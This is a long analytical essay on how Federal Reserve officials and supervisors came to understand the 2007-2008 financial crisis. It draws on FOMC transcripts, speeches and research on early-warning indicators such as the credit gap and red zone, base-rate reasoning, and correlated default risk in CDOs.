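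At 8:45 the next morning, the FOMC held a conference call. The European Central Bank had lent banks almost €95 billion on the day of the freeze and just lent another €61 billion. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, records Bernanke explaining that subprime assets were not trading and "nobody knows what they're worth". Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, joked that markets were working fine and that the quantities "just happen to be zero right now in some of them".

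Lockhart asked whether any European or Japanese institutions were in serious trouble. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, said he had no direct information. Foreign supervisors had not told him of a solvency problem at any major European institution, he said, "but that doesn't mean there isn't one". He assumed that a good deal of subprime debt had ended up in Europe. Frederic Mishkin, a governor, asked exactly how European banks were using the emergency money to replace lost funding. William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, did not know.

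Geithner was more confident about the large American banks. He saw no sign of funding pressure at the major, more diversified ones, and said some of them reported money flowing in. He was relying partly on the banks' own account, which was probably accurate that morning, since frightened investors often move money into big banks. But a bank could be taking in money and still own securities that would later lose value.

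Bernanke's remark about prices is weaker evidence of lost understanding than it first appears. Even an excellent examiner cannot look up the price of a security that nobody is trading. The examiner could still estimate the likely losses by studying the mortgages behind it, and a supervisor who could do that could still judge the risk. Nobody on the call proposed this, but it was a short emergency call about how much to lend.

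A week later, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* of August 17, 2007 said that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably". The public learned within ten days that the Fed had become more worried, but not that its chairman thought nobody could value the assets at the center of the trouble.

### What Bernanke and Dudley said in October

Bernanke gave his account of the August turmoil to the Economic Club of New York on October 15. He said that many investors had relied on the rating agencies and never evaluated the complicated securities themselves. When they lost confidence in the ratings, they stopped buying. The Fed could lend to banks, but he acknowledged that no amount of lending would solve the problem of valuing the securities. He also said that "the banking system is healthy".

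Afterwards Henry Kaufman, a former Salomon Brothers economist, asked Bernanke what information would help him make better policy. "I would like to know what those damn things are worth," Bernanke answered. Bloomberg, as quoted by Naked Capitalism, reported this as a joke. But he had told the FOMC the same thing in earnest nine weeks earlier, so he had realized it before he was willing to say it in public.

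Bernanke described the missing prices as a problem for investors, who would need time to gather information. He did not suggest that the Fed's examiners should already have known roughly what the banks' holdings were worth. Yves Smith, who wrote the Naked Capitalism blog, suspected a problem with supervision as well, a subject officials were still avoiding. Replying to a reader under the post, Smith wrote that the banks the Fed regulated had probably been either putting a favorable spin on their results or fooling themselves, "and therefore the Fed along with them".

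Two days after Bernanke's speech, Dudley (2007), in *May You Live in Interesting Times*, listed five things he had "never expected to see—ever". One was triple-A mortgage securities selling for 85 or 90 cents on the dollar. Another was the US Treasury almost failing to find enough buyers for some of its short-term debt, even though investors were rushing to own that kind of debt.

Another of the five involved commercial paper. Investors were demanding a higher return on some paper backed by both a pool of real assets and a bank's full guarantee than on paper the same bank had issued with no assets behind it. The assets should have made the guaranteed paper at least as safe, but investors were treating them as a reason to stay away.

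Dudley then returned to the puzzle Bernanke had raised in August, of how subprime losses could have disrupted so many markets. He expected those losses to be $100 billion to $200 billion, about as much as American shareholders might gain or lose when the stock market moved by 1 percent, as it often did in a day. He explained that subprime mortgages were included in a wide range of securities, many of them highly rated, and that investors who could not tell which ones were affected avoided them all. Banks then had to fund loans and investment vehicles that investors would no longer finance. He said it "remains uncertain" how much would return to the banks' books.

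Dudley's speech is more informative than Bernanke's joke because Dudley specified what he had thought impossible. He was also early in admitting publicly that he did not know where the burden would fall. But in discussing this uncertainty, he focused mainly on how much banks would have to fund and seemed less worried about how much they might lose. He thought the situation was improving, partly because the shares of large firms that announced losses had generally been rising.

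### The meeting of December 11, 2007

Abolafia opens the book with three remarks from the transcripts. The second is by Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed: "I'm confused, and I don't understand the situation." In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of December 11, 2007*, Fisher had just listened to colleagues give conflicting reports on growth and inflation. He recalled the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow's saying that anyone who isn't confused doesn't really understand the situation, and the others laughed. He then described a fairly strong economy in Texas and warned against overreacting to Wall Street's troubles. He was half joking about economic forecasts, so the line is poor evidence that he could not understand CDOs.

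Dudley's briefing earlier that morning is much better evidence of what officials had learned. He reported that even the safest slices of CDOs, the super-senior tranches, were now vulnerable. Their ratings assumed that the mortgage pools behind a CDO would not all go bad together, and Dudley explained why that assumption failed as average losses rose.

Suppose a CDO owns one tranche from each of 100 mortgage pools, and each tranche starts to lose money once its pool has lost 12 percent. If pool losses are spread evenly between 5 and 15 percent, about 30 of the tranches lose money. If they are spread evenly between 10 and 20 percent, about 80 do. The average pool loss has risen by half, from 10 to 15 percent, but the number of damaged tranches has almost tripled, and most of the CDO's tranches now lose money together.

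Dudley illustrated the danger with a study by UBS. Its base case assumed that subprime mortgages would lose about 11 percent. CDOs made from the weaker tranches would then lose around 20 percent, but their super-senior slices would lose almost nothing. If mortgage losses were 50 percent higher, losses on those CDOs would triple and their super-senior slices would lose about half their value. UBS had underwritten CDOs like these and was raising new capital after heavy losses. The FOMC was learning how the securities behaved from a firm that had badly misjudged them, although its analysts' published research is not the same as its traders' valuations.

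Geithner told colleagues that the complexity of the securities made it very hard for markets to know the total losses or "who is most exposed to them". He did not say that supervisors had the same difficulty. Kohn, by then the Fed's vice chairman, said that the losses revealed in the first weeks of November were much larger than anyone had expected and included losses on assets that had seemed to be of higher quality. Less than two months earlier, Bernanke had called the banking system healthy.

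Dudley had clearly explained how CDOs lost money, but that did not tell him who owned or had insured them, and he underestimated how far the losses would spread. He believed that "we may have finally defined the broad dimensions of the crisis" and that most of the firms likely to suffer might already be known. He mentioned Citigroup, UBS, Washington Mutual, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the bond insurer MBIA. He did not mention Lehman Brothers, AIG or Bear Stearns, which collapsed three months later.

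The transcript of this meeting only partly supports the view of Fligstein and colleagues that members still barely recognized a serious crisis in December 2007. Janet Yellen, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that a credit crunch and a recession seemed "all too real", and Geithner thought a deep, long recession was plausible. But Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed thought the damage to the wider economy was limited, and the Fed's staff still forecast no recession, although one had already begun.

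The committee cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. In its public *FOMC statement* of December 11, 2007, it said strains in financial markets had increased in recent weeks. The statement did not mention that officials now expected trouble in the safest part of the CDO market.

### The Senior Supervisors Group's study

In the autumn of 2007, seven supervisory agencies from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland began a joint review of how large firms had fared during the turmoil, according to the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2008). They examined 11 of the largest banking and securities firms, as The CFO's *Stress test* notes. On March 6, 2008, they published the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

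The firms that did better shared information more effectively across their businesses and had more rigorous internal methods for valuing securities. They also managed their cash, capital and balance sheets together, and their risk measures responded to changing conditions. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices* lists the three businesses where these differences mattered most: creating and trading CDOs, lending to heavily indebted companies, and running SIVs and similar vehicles.

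If some firms valued their holdings better than others, "nobody knows what they're worth" was too sweeping. Nobody knew the exact price, but those firms had a better idea of how much they might lose. A supervisor who had asked several banks to value the same CDO tranche in 2006 might have found large differences in their answers and asked why. Examiners who looked at each bank's controls separately were less likely to notice those differences.

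The study is not strong evidence that these practices protected firms. The supervisors already knew which of the 11 firms had suffered most, so they may have judged the practices of the others too favorably. A firm could also have avoided heavy losses by staying out of CDOs. More importantly for dating when supervisors recognized that they no longer understood, they were assessing the firms' practices, not their own. The CFO took the report to mean that banks had lacked a full picture of their risks. Examiners had relied on those banks to measure the risks, so they could hardly have had a full picture either, but supervisors would have had to review their own work to reach that conclusion.

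### Misreadings before and after Lehman

Officials kept reassuring the public about large firms well into 2008. On February 27, Bernanke told senators that he did not expect serious problems at the largest banks. In July he said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "in no danger of failing", less than two months before the government took control of them. He may have been more worried than he sounded, since a public warning from the Fed's chairman could have brought down either company. But Geithner had similarly said in March that it was very hard to conclude that the banking system as a whole had too little capital.

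The FOMC met again on September 16, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, when AIG was close to collapse. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said it was "too soon to know" whether officials had made the right decision about Lehman, according to the transcript quoted by CNNMoney. Bernanke saw no reason to change interest rates, and the committee left them alone. Officials could reasonably have thought that emergency loans were a better tool, and the Fed did rescue AIG with a loan, so the decision does not by itself prove that they had misread the danger. Yet three weeks later Bernanke told an emergency meeting that virtually all markets were either not functioning or under extreme stress, and the Fed cut rates twice in October.

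Members differed greatly in how well they understood what was happening. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong names five people who broadly understood the situation in 2008: Dudley, Yellen, Rosengren, Mishkin and Kohn. He contrasts them with the many members who congratulated themselves in mid-September on having had the strength not to rescue Lehman. DeLong was reading the transcripts in 2014 and admitted that he could not put himself back into the 2008 frame of mind, so he probably favored people whose fears came true. Still, his list includes Kohn, who had defended the view in 2005 that new financial instruments made the system more resilient and who seems to have changed his mind a good deal by 2008.

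In December 2008 a participant told the FOMC that "we are in uncharted waters, but we are groping our way forward." Around then the Fed expected unemployment to peak at 8.25 percent, well below the level it reached the following year. Everyone on the committee knew by then that there was a crisis, but they still had no reliable estimate of the damage.

### When officials questioned their own methods

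Officials admitted in stages that their supervision had faults. In March 2008 the FSA said it had supervised Northern Rock badly, but it kept its general approach. Christopher Cox went further in September and blamed the design of the SEC's voluntary program for investment banks. Both still believed that firms could mostly be trusted to control their own risks.

Greenspan came closest to saying he no longer understood. On October 23, 2008, almost three years after leaving the Fed, he told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself included, were in a state of "shocked disbelief". He said he had found a flaw in his understanding of how the world worked, but did not know how significant or permanent it was. When Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, suggested that Greenspan's ideology had not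 worked, Greenspan agreed and said he was shocked because he had seen it work exceptionally well for 40 years or more. He also criticized banks' risk models for relying mostly on data from two decades of euphoria.

Unlike Bernanke's remarks about prices, this admission had consequences for supervision, because examiners had shifted from checking assets to checking controls partly on the assumption that a bank wanted its controls to work. If self-interest was not enough to make banks careful, supervisors needed some independent way to judge their risks. Greenspan's 40 years of evidence also resembled the clean record of Rajan's insurance seller, which proved very little. But he was a retired official answering hostile questions about a belief, and he did not describe what examiners had failed to see at any bank. The testimony shows what he was prepared to concede by October 2008, and he may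 have had doubts earlier.

In January 2009, the New York Fed's managers named skill gaps as their chief supervisory risk. One missing skill was judging the risk that a bank's trading partners would fail to pay. Geithner had been unable to answer a similar question about Europe in August 2007. The supervision group increased its staff by 18 percent, mostly in 2009, according to the Federal Reserve memorandum from that November. The memorandum warned that hiring so many people at once was itself a risk, because many of them knew the industry but had not learned to think like supervisors.

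In public, officials still often emphasized gaps in the rules. Bernanke told the television program 60 Minutes in March 2009 that AIG had been "operating out of the sight of regulators", which suggests that it needed a supervisor. The OTS had already been responsible for supervising the whole group, but had not understood or had not acted on the risks AIG was taking.

In its confidential November memorandum, the Federal Reserve told reviewers to find out whether New York's examiners tested what banks had done to correct a problem or accepted "bank management assertions". The Fed had not yet made a finding, but it was formally asking whether its examiners could judge a bank without taking the bank's word for it. This came more than two years after Bernanke said that nobody knew what the securities were worth.

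## Whether prices and statistical indicators gave usable warning

Officials admitted that they could not value mortgage securities only after the losses had begun. In earlier years they had heard warnings from people such as Rajan and reassurance from people such as Kohn, and both sides had evidence. To choose between them without hindsight, an impartial observer in 2005 could have looked at market prices, which reflect the opinions of people with money at stake. The observer could also have used an early-warning indicator, a measure such as credit growth that signals a higher chance of crisis when it passes a threshold.

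### Calm prices until the summer of 2007

Broad market prices gave almost no warning. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Towards an operational framework for financial stability*, plotted two measures of investors' fears. One was an index of financial stress built from American share prices, bond yields and similar figures. The other used the price of credit default swaps on large banks and insurers to estimate what investors would charge to insure against enormous losses across the financial system. Both rose sharply only in the second half of 2007, after the trouble had started. Until that summer, investors accepted unusually little extra interest on risky bonds, and option prices implied that they expected markets to stay calm.

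Borio and Drehmann, who worked at the BIS, compared such measures to thermometers, which show the present temperature, when policymakers needed barometers, which help forecast the weather. Banks' accounts had the same weakness. Profits tend to be high and provisions for bad loans low while banks are taking on risk, because the losses come later.

If Borio and White were right that measures of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, an observer should treat very calm markets as a bad sign. Greenspan hinted at this in 2005, when he said that history "has not dealt kindly with the aftermath of" long periods of low risk premiums. But investors also accept low premiums when risks really are low. Kohn and the New York Fed's staff had read the same calm prices as support for their optimism, and the prices alone could not prove them wrong. An observer needed other evidence, such as how much people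 had borrowed, to judge whether the calm was justified.

### The credit gap

The BIS had published a way to use that evidence three years before Rajan's speech. *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) examined 34 fairly wealthy countries from 1960 to 1999. Combining countries was essential because each has so few crises. The list it used contained 38 crises after 1970, only one of which was American, in 1984.

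Their main measure was the credit gap:

credit gap = (private debt ÷ GDP × 100) − the trend of that ratio

If households and companies owe 150 percent of a year's national output and the trend is 143 percent, the gap is 7 percentage points. The gap can open through one year of very fast lending or several years of moderately fast lending, which is why it worked better than a single year's credit growth. Borio and Lowe also calculated the trend for each year using only data up to that year, so an official in 1985 could have worked out the same gap for 1985.

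They then tried different thresholds. A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. With a threshold of 4 points, the credit gap signaled 79 percent of crises within a year and gave false alarms about 18 percent of the time. When they also required share prices to be 40 percent above trend, false alarms fell to less than 5 percent, but the signal caught only 42 percent of crises. They would have preferred property prices, but most countries lacked long enough records.

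These results slightly overstate how well the method worked. Borio and Lowe chose the thresholds after seeing how they performed on the same crises. They also counted a signal as correct if it first appeared in the year of the crisis, when it might have been too late to act on. However, their list of crises left out the early 1990s, when the American and British financial systems were under severe strain, so an alarm then would have counted as false.

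### How the indicator performed in 2007 and 2008

A better test of any indicator is a crisis that its designers had not yet seen. In October 2008 Borio and Drehmann applied a revised indicator to 18 industrial countries, adding property prices and setting the thresholds using data up to 2003. The revised indicator signalled a crisis when the credit gap exceeded 6 points and either property prices were at least 15 percent above trend or share prices were at least 60 percent above trend. In the earlier data it had predicted 69 percent of crises within three years, with false alarms in about 8 percent of other years.

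For the United States, the date of the warning signal depended on the house price index. The signal appeared in 2001 with an index of ten large cities, in 2003 with a broader index from the same company, and in 2005 with the federal government's index. All three dates fall before the crisis, but an official in 2003 could have chosen an index to support either conclusion, that there was a signal or that there wasn't. The official would also have needed a better method than the one published in 2002, which combined credit and share prices. American share prices fell below trend after the technology boom, so that method would have shown no danger by the middle of the decade.

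Other countries were a harder test of the indicator. By one definition, a country had a crisis if its government bought bank assets, put capital into banks or extended guarantees well beyond ordinary depositors. Fourteen of the 18 countries met that definition, and the indicator had signaled nine of those crises. It missed the crises in Germany, Switzerland, Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands, and it gave false alarms for Denmark and New Zealand, although a Danish bank had already failed. *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, a BIS article from March 2009, called indicators of this kind "fairly successful".

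That judgment depends heavily on the property threshold. The table below gives the share of crises that the indicator signaled within three years.

| Property prices above trend by | Crises up to 2003 | The 14 countries in 2007 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 69% | 64% |
| 20% | 69% | 36% |
| 25% | 62% | 7% |

The three versions looked almost equally good on the earlier crises, and the strictest one gave the fewest false alarms. A careful official in 2003 might well have chosen the strictest version, which would then have caught one crisis out of 14.

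A plausible reason the indicator failed in Germany and Switzerland is that it measured borrowing inside each country, while German and Swiss banks lost money on investments abroad. A Swiss supervisor who watched only Swiss borrowing would have learned little about the American CDOs that UBS held.

### What Rose and Spiegel could not explain

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked whether conditions before the crisis could have shown which countries would suffer most. They considered more than sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, rising house and share prices, trade imbalances and foreign reserves. Because the severity of the crisis cannot be observed directly, they used a statistical model to infer it from its effects. They could not link most popular explanations to the pattern of damage across countries. This made them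 skeptical of early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will start.

In a companion paper, Rose and Spiegel tested whether the crisis had spread from the United States through trade or investment. Countries with large American exposures did no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better. This counts against the idea that Germany's and Switzerland's losses came from the United States. But American assets include Treasury debt, which investors rushed to buy during the crisis, as well as CDOs, so a country's total exposure may be a poor measure of its banks' holdings of the assets that collapsed.

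Their result is limited evidence against the credit gap, because they asked which countries suffered in 2008 rather than whether the gap predicts crises in general. Suppose smokers get a disease more often than other people, and an epidemic then infects almost everyone. A researcher who studied only the epidemic might find that smoking did not explain who became ill, even though it predicted illness in every ordinary year. Similarly, the 2008 shock began in a few countries and hit nearly every country at once. A single episode of that kind is a poor test of an indicator, so researchers also need to examine many crises over many years.

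But Rose and Spiegel did expose a real danger, which is that with sixty candidates, somebody can always find one or two that fit the last crisis. *Banking crises and recessions*, a 2011 Bank of England discussion paper, illustrates the problem. Its statistical model showed a raised risk of a British banking crisis in the mid-to-late 2000s, higher than in many other rich countries. But some of the relationships in the model seem to have changed after 2005, and it probably identified the 2009 recession no earlier than ordinary forecasters did.

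### The red zone

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A crisis began in 4 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year). Credit growth alone predicted crises poorly, but credit and price growth together predicted them much better. They placed a country in the household "red zone" when its three-year growth in household debt ranked in the top fifth of all observations and its growth in house prices ranked in the top third. A business red zone used company debt and share prices.

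A crisis followed within three years in 37 percent of country-years in the household red zone and 45 percent of those in the business red zone, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues estimated that, when overheating in other countries was also taken into account, the American risk of a crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. Germany was nowhere near either zone in 2007, but its estimated risk was 37 percent because so many other countries were in a red zone.

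The researchers who defined the household red zone wrote after 2008 and knew which pattern to look for, so they checked for hindsight by repeating the analysis using only data from before 2000. The link between the red zone and later crises was stronger in those years. It weakened somewhat when they also set the cutoffs from the older data, but it did not disappear. Economists in 2000 could have discovered that debt-financed housing booms were dangerous, although they would have had to assemble the data and think to look for the link.

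Researchers have since reconstructed some of that data, and the improved list of crises that Greenwood and colleagues used did not exist in 2005. Red-zone years also come in runs, and many countries boomed at the same time in the mid-2000s, so the 114 household red-zone years provide far fewer than 114 independent tests.

The next table compares how often several signals were right. The studies used different countries and lists of crises, so small differences mean little.

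| Signal | Time allowed | Crises caught | False alarms in other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borio and Lowe: credit gap above 4 points | 1 year | 79% | 18% |
| Borio and Drehmann: credit with property or share prices, to 2003 | 3 years | 69% | 8% |
| Greenwood and colleagues: household or business red zone | 3 years | 64% | 21% |
| Greenwood and colleagues: looser "yellow zone" for either sector | 3 years | 82% | 59% |

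### What an alarm means when crises are rare

A signal that catches most crises can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose crises begin in 4 percent of country-years, and a signal catches 70 percent of them but also gives false alarms in 15 percent of other years. In 1,000 country-years there will be 40 crises, of which the signal catches 28. There will also be 960 years without a crisis, and the signal will give an alarm in 144 of them. The probability that an alarm means a crisis is therefore:

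28 ÷ (28 + 144) ≈ 0.16

An official who predicted a crisis whenever the alarm sounded would be wrong about five times out of six. The alarm would still be informative, because without one the chance of a crisis is only 12 in 828, or about 1.4 percent. A crisis is therefore more than ten times as likely with an alarm as without one.

The odds also depend on how long the official is willing to wait. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, about 12 percent of country-years preceded a crisis within three years. If the signal caught the same share of those years and gave false alarms at the same rate, an alarm would be right about 39 percent of the time. This is close to the red-zone figures, and most of the improvement over 16 percent comes from allowing more time. An official who acts on a three-year warning must be prepared to appear wrong for two years or longer. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting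 Crises, Part I* reports that one version of the American credit gap stayed above 5 percent every year from 2001.

### When to act on a probable false alarm

Whether an official should act on a 16 percent chance depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the potential loss. People weigh the same things when they insure their houses, although most houses never burn down.

Greenwood and colleagues assumed, based on a review of earlier studies, that a financial crisis costs about 150 percent of a year's national output, spread over many years. A 16 percent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about 24 percent of a year's output. A precaution that costs 1 percent of a year's output, whether or not a crisis follows, is worth taking only if it would reduce the cost of a crisis by more than about 4 percent.

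In their example, a large increase in bank capital would make a coming crisis 30 percent less severe, but would lower output by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming. They calculated that officials should act once the chance of a crisis within three years passed 31 percent, the chance they estimated for the United States in 2002. Never acting, whatever the signal, would make sense only if the extra capital reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2 percent or less.

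The weak part of this argument is the harm done by acting on a warning, which nobody has measured well. Greenwood and colleagues found that economies grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms and took this as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But they measured growth after booms that ended quietly, which doesn't show how much growth a country would have lost if its central bank had raised interest rates sharply to stop the boom.

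A supervisor does much less harm than a central bank by responding to a false alarm. Higher interest rates affect every borrower in the country, while a supervisor can respond by asking ten banks to value the same CDO tranche. Borio and Lowe argued in 2002 that supervisors could act on weaker evidence than central banks, partly because the public would criticize supervisors less for tightening standards unnecessarily.

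Even a supervisor who accepted this arithmetic might have hesitated to contradict confident markets. Borio and Drehmann therefore preferred rules that would make banks build capital automatically as credit grew, so that officials would not have to declare a boom dangerous or defend that opinion every year until it ended.

All these indicators measure danger in the economy, not whether supervisors understand the banks. A country with a large credit gap can still have excellent examiners, so the American alarm of 2001 to 2005 cannot show when supervisors' understanding began to decline. It does show that they had a reason to check how well they understood mortgage risk, at a time when New York's Citigroup team was understaffed.

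### What insiders believed

A supervisor might have uncovered any private expectations of a crash by questioning bankers more aggressively. But if the bankers sincerely expected no crash, even their honest answers would have misled the supervisor.

In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Kristopher Gerardi, Andreas Lehnert, Shane Sherlund and Paul Willen examined what mortgage analysts at investment banks had written before the crisis. Lehnert was the economist who had reassured the FOMC about mortgage risk in June 2005. The paper found that the analysts understood fairly well what falling house prices would do to subprime loans but thought a large fall very unlikely. In August 2005, for example, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17 percent of its value if house prices fell 5 percent a year for three years. They called this scenario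 a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5 percent.

The analysts were roughly right about the mechanism but wrong about the probability. Even so, a 5 percent chance of a meltdown should have mattered more to a supervisor than to someone buying a single bond, because the buyer could hold other assets, while a national fall in house prices would damage every subprime pool in the country at once. A supervisor could have accepted the analysts' view of house prices and still used their figures to ask which firms could survive the meltdown.

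Analysts may write what their employers want to sell, so their reports are imperfect evidence of what they believe. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong instead compared the personal home purchases of 400 securitization managers with those of stock analysts and of lawyers who did not specialize in property. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold their homes near the peak, or at least avoided buying more property. The managers in the study did neither, and many bought second homes or moved to more expensive houses during the boom.

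This is good evidence against the theory that the people assembling mortgage securities generally knew what was coming. They may still have been careless, since someone who earns a bonus for each deal has little reason to investigate an unpleasant possibility and may come to believe sincerely whatever is convenient. The evidence also cannot show what every lender knew about particular loans. A manager at New Century could know that a borrower's income was invented and still expect rising house prices to cover the loss.

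Sincere optimism was in some ways worse for supervisors than fraud, because an examiner can catch a liar by finding a document that contradicts the story, but no such document exists when everyone at the bank makes the same mistake.

### Was it reasonable to disagree?

In a 2010 Boston Fed paper, *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Christopher Foote and Willen reviewed what economists had thought of house prices before the crash. They found that some had been pessimistic and more had been optimistic, but most had taken no position. They argued that economic theory gives little guidance on the correct price of an asset such as a house, so the optimists of 2005 had been wrong but not unreasonable.

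Richard Alford, a former New York Fed economist, objected in *Fed Abandoned Its Duty in Pre-Crisis Housing Bubble Posture* that this was the wrong standard for officials. He argued that an economist may stay neutral, but the Fed had to set policy one way or the other. If theory could not prove that a bubble existed, it could not rule one out either. The Fed should have asked what would happen if it assumed there was no bubble and was wrong. In his view, it instead treated the more likely possibility as certain.

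This objection is persuasive. Like the base-rate example, it implies that an official who thinks a bubble is less than 50% likely may still have good reason to prepare for one.

But Alford overstated the case in claiming that the Fed would not have been surprised by the crisis if it had done this research. In June 2005 the Fed examined what a 20 percent fall in house prices would do, and the results were reassuring because the model left out the banks. Studying an unlikely event helps only if someone also traces the losses to the firms that would bear them.

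Potter (2011), a senior New York Fed economist, later conceded much of the argument in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*. He wrote that staff had looked for convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, found none, and therefore played down the risk of a large fall in prices. He thought a more robust approach would have set the bar "much lower than convincing evidence". He also blamed the staff's failure to analyze new kinds of mortgage finance, which he linked to their assumption that markets were efficient.

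The forecasts were very poor. In October 2007 the New York Fed's staff predicted that the economy would grow 2.6 percent in 2008, and past errors suggested that such a forecast would usually be within 1.3 points of the actual figure. Output instead shrank by 3.3 percent, according to estimates available in 2011. Until the autumn of 2008, the staff put the probability of a recession as deep as the one that occurred at no more than 15 percent. Most private forecasters did equally badly.

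### Why people remember the successful warnings

Potter acknowledged that the economist Nouriel Roubini and others who distrusted the long calm had judged the danger much better than his staff. This does not establish that officials should have listened to Roubini, because one success is not enough to tell how often a forecaster is right. Replying to readers, Potter noted that, over long periods, the average of many forecasts has been at least as accurate as any individual forecaster's, although the average failed badly in this case.

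Some commentators will predict a crisis correctly by chance. If 1,000 people who know nothing about finance each have a 4 percent chance in any year of announcing that a crisis is about to begin, on average 40 of them will do so just before a real crisis. Afterwards, journalists can find 40 people with dated, published predictions that came true, but only one or two of them would be likely to predict the next crisis too. Someone who predicts a crisis every year will never miss one, but if crises begin in 4 percent of years, that person will be wrong 24 times out of 25.

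The same problem affects the history of the warnings before 2008. Rajan, Born, Gramlich and Brennan are well known largely because of what happened afterwards. A fair comparison would include every conference paper and congressional witness that predicted a financial disaster in those years, whether or not it came, but no one has compiled such a list. Early-warning indicators are valuable partly because researchers count their false alarms. But they are also subject to selection, since economists who try many variables and thresholds tend to publish the ones that worked.

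An official in 2005 could not have known whether the warnings would prove right, but could have checked some of the facts in them. For example, GAO's complaint about the missing record of dealers' exposures was correct when GAO made it, regardless of whether a crisis followed.

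## Why a slow loss of understanding can show itself suddenly

For years before 2007, examiners themselves checked fewer of the banks' assets and lost experienced colleagues, while the banks' products grew more complicated. Yet within only a few days in August 2007, senior officials began admitting that they could not value the banks' securities. Economists and computer scientists have several explanations for how a weakness can grow for years without showing and then appear all at once. The explanations differ on whether anyone could have seen the weakness beforehand, and therefore on whether more examiners or better data would have helped.

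### One hundred loans

Suppose an arranger pools 100 equal loans every year and sells a top tranche that loses money only if more than 15 of them default. Each loan has a 5 percent chance of defaulting. If the loans default independently of one another, the chance of more than 15 defaults is the sum, for every number k from 16 to 100, of

C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 100. The sum is about 0.00004, or 1 in 27,000, so the tranche looks extremely safe.

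Now suppose the loans are all exposed to the same risk, such as a national fall in house prices. In nine years out of ten the default rate is 3 percent, and in the tenth it is 23 percent. The average is still 5 percent (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23). But in a bad year the pool has about a 97 percent chance of more than 15 defaults, so the "safe" tranche loses money in nearly one year out of ten.

| Assumption about the loans | Average defaults per year | Chance of more than 15 |
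|---|---|---|
| Independent, always 5% | 5 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 3% in nine years out of ten, 23% in the tenth | 5 | Nearly 1 in 10 |
| Independent, always 3% | 3 | 1 in 19 million |

If an analyst believes the first row but the second is true, there is a 59 percent chance of seeing five good years in a row. In those years about 15 of the 500 loans will default, when the analyst expected 25. The analyst will naturally conclude that the loans are better than they seemed and move to the third row, which makes the tranche look about 700 times safer than before. The real danger has not changed. A dangerous investment usually produces good results, as with the hidden tail risk that Rajan saw in fund managers' pay.

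The analyst's confidence grows a little every year, then collapses in a single year. If 23 loans default, no one can go on believing in the third row, and everyone who used the same assumption learns at the same time that it was wrong.

### Small errors in CDOs

CDOs magnified mistakes of this kind. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors got back half its value if it did. Bonds in the same pool tended somewhat to default together (a correlation of 0.20), but the pools were independent. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche the rest. The paper then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points, creating a "CDO-squared". A CDO made from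 the weaker tranches of mortgage securities works the same way.

They gave the middle tranche of the second pool a triple-A rating, which assumed that the bonds had a 5 percent risk of default. Then they asked what would happen if the bonds were somewhat riskier.

| True chance that a bond defaults | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as assumed | Triple-A | Triple-A |
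| 7.5% | Still triple-A | Lowest investment grade |
| 10% | Loses 0.01% of its expected payoff | Loses half its expected payoff |

The middle tranche of an original pool starts to lose money when more than 12 of its 100 bonds default. A modest rise in the default rate pushes many of the 40 pools past that point, as Dudley explained to the FOMC in December 2007. A mistake about correlation has a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60, the middle tranche of the second pool lost a quarter of its expected payoff.

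Coval and colleagues chose their numbers to resemble the broad market rather than any actual CDO. They also assumed that the pools were independent, which was generous because subprime pools all depended on American house prices. Still, the rating agencies' record fits the simulation well. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs made from asset-backed securities, including 14 percent of those it had originally rated triple-A.

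According to Moody's, CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6 percent of the market in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. The same error about default rates that would have done little harm in 1998 could therefore do far more by 2006. Supervisors could have followed this change year by year, but they were not yet forced by losses to ask what it meant.

An outsider found the weak assumption before the losses became widespread. On a conference call on March 22, 2007, an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked the rating agency Fitch what drove its model of subprime securities. Fitch's staff said the model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. It would break down completely if prices fell 1 or 2 percent a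 year, and the damage might reach the double-A or triple-A tranches.

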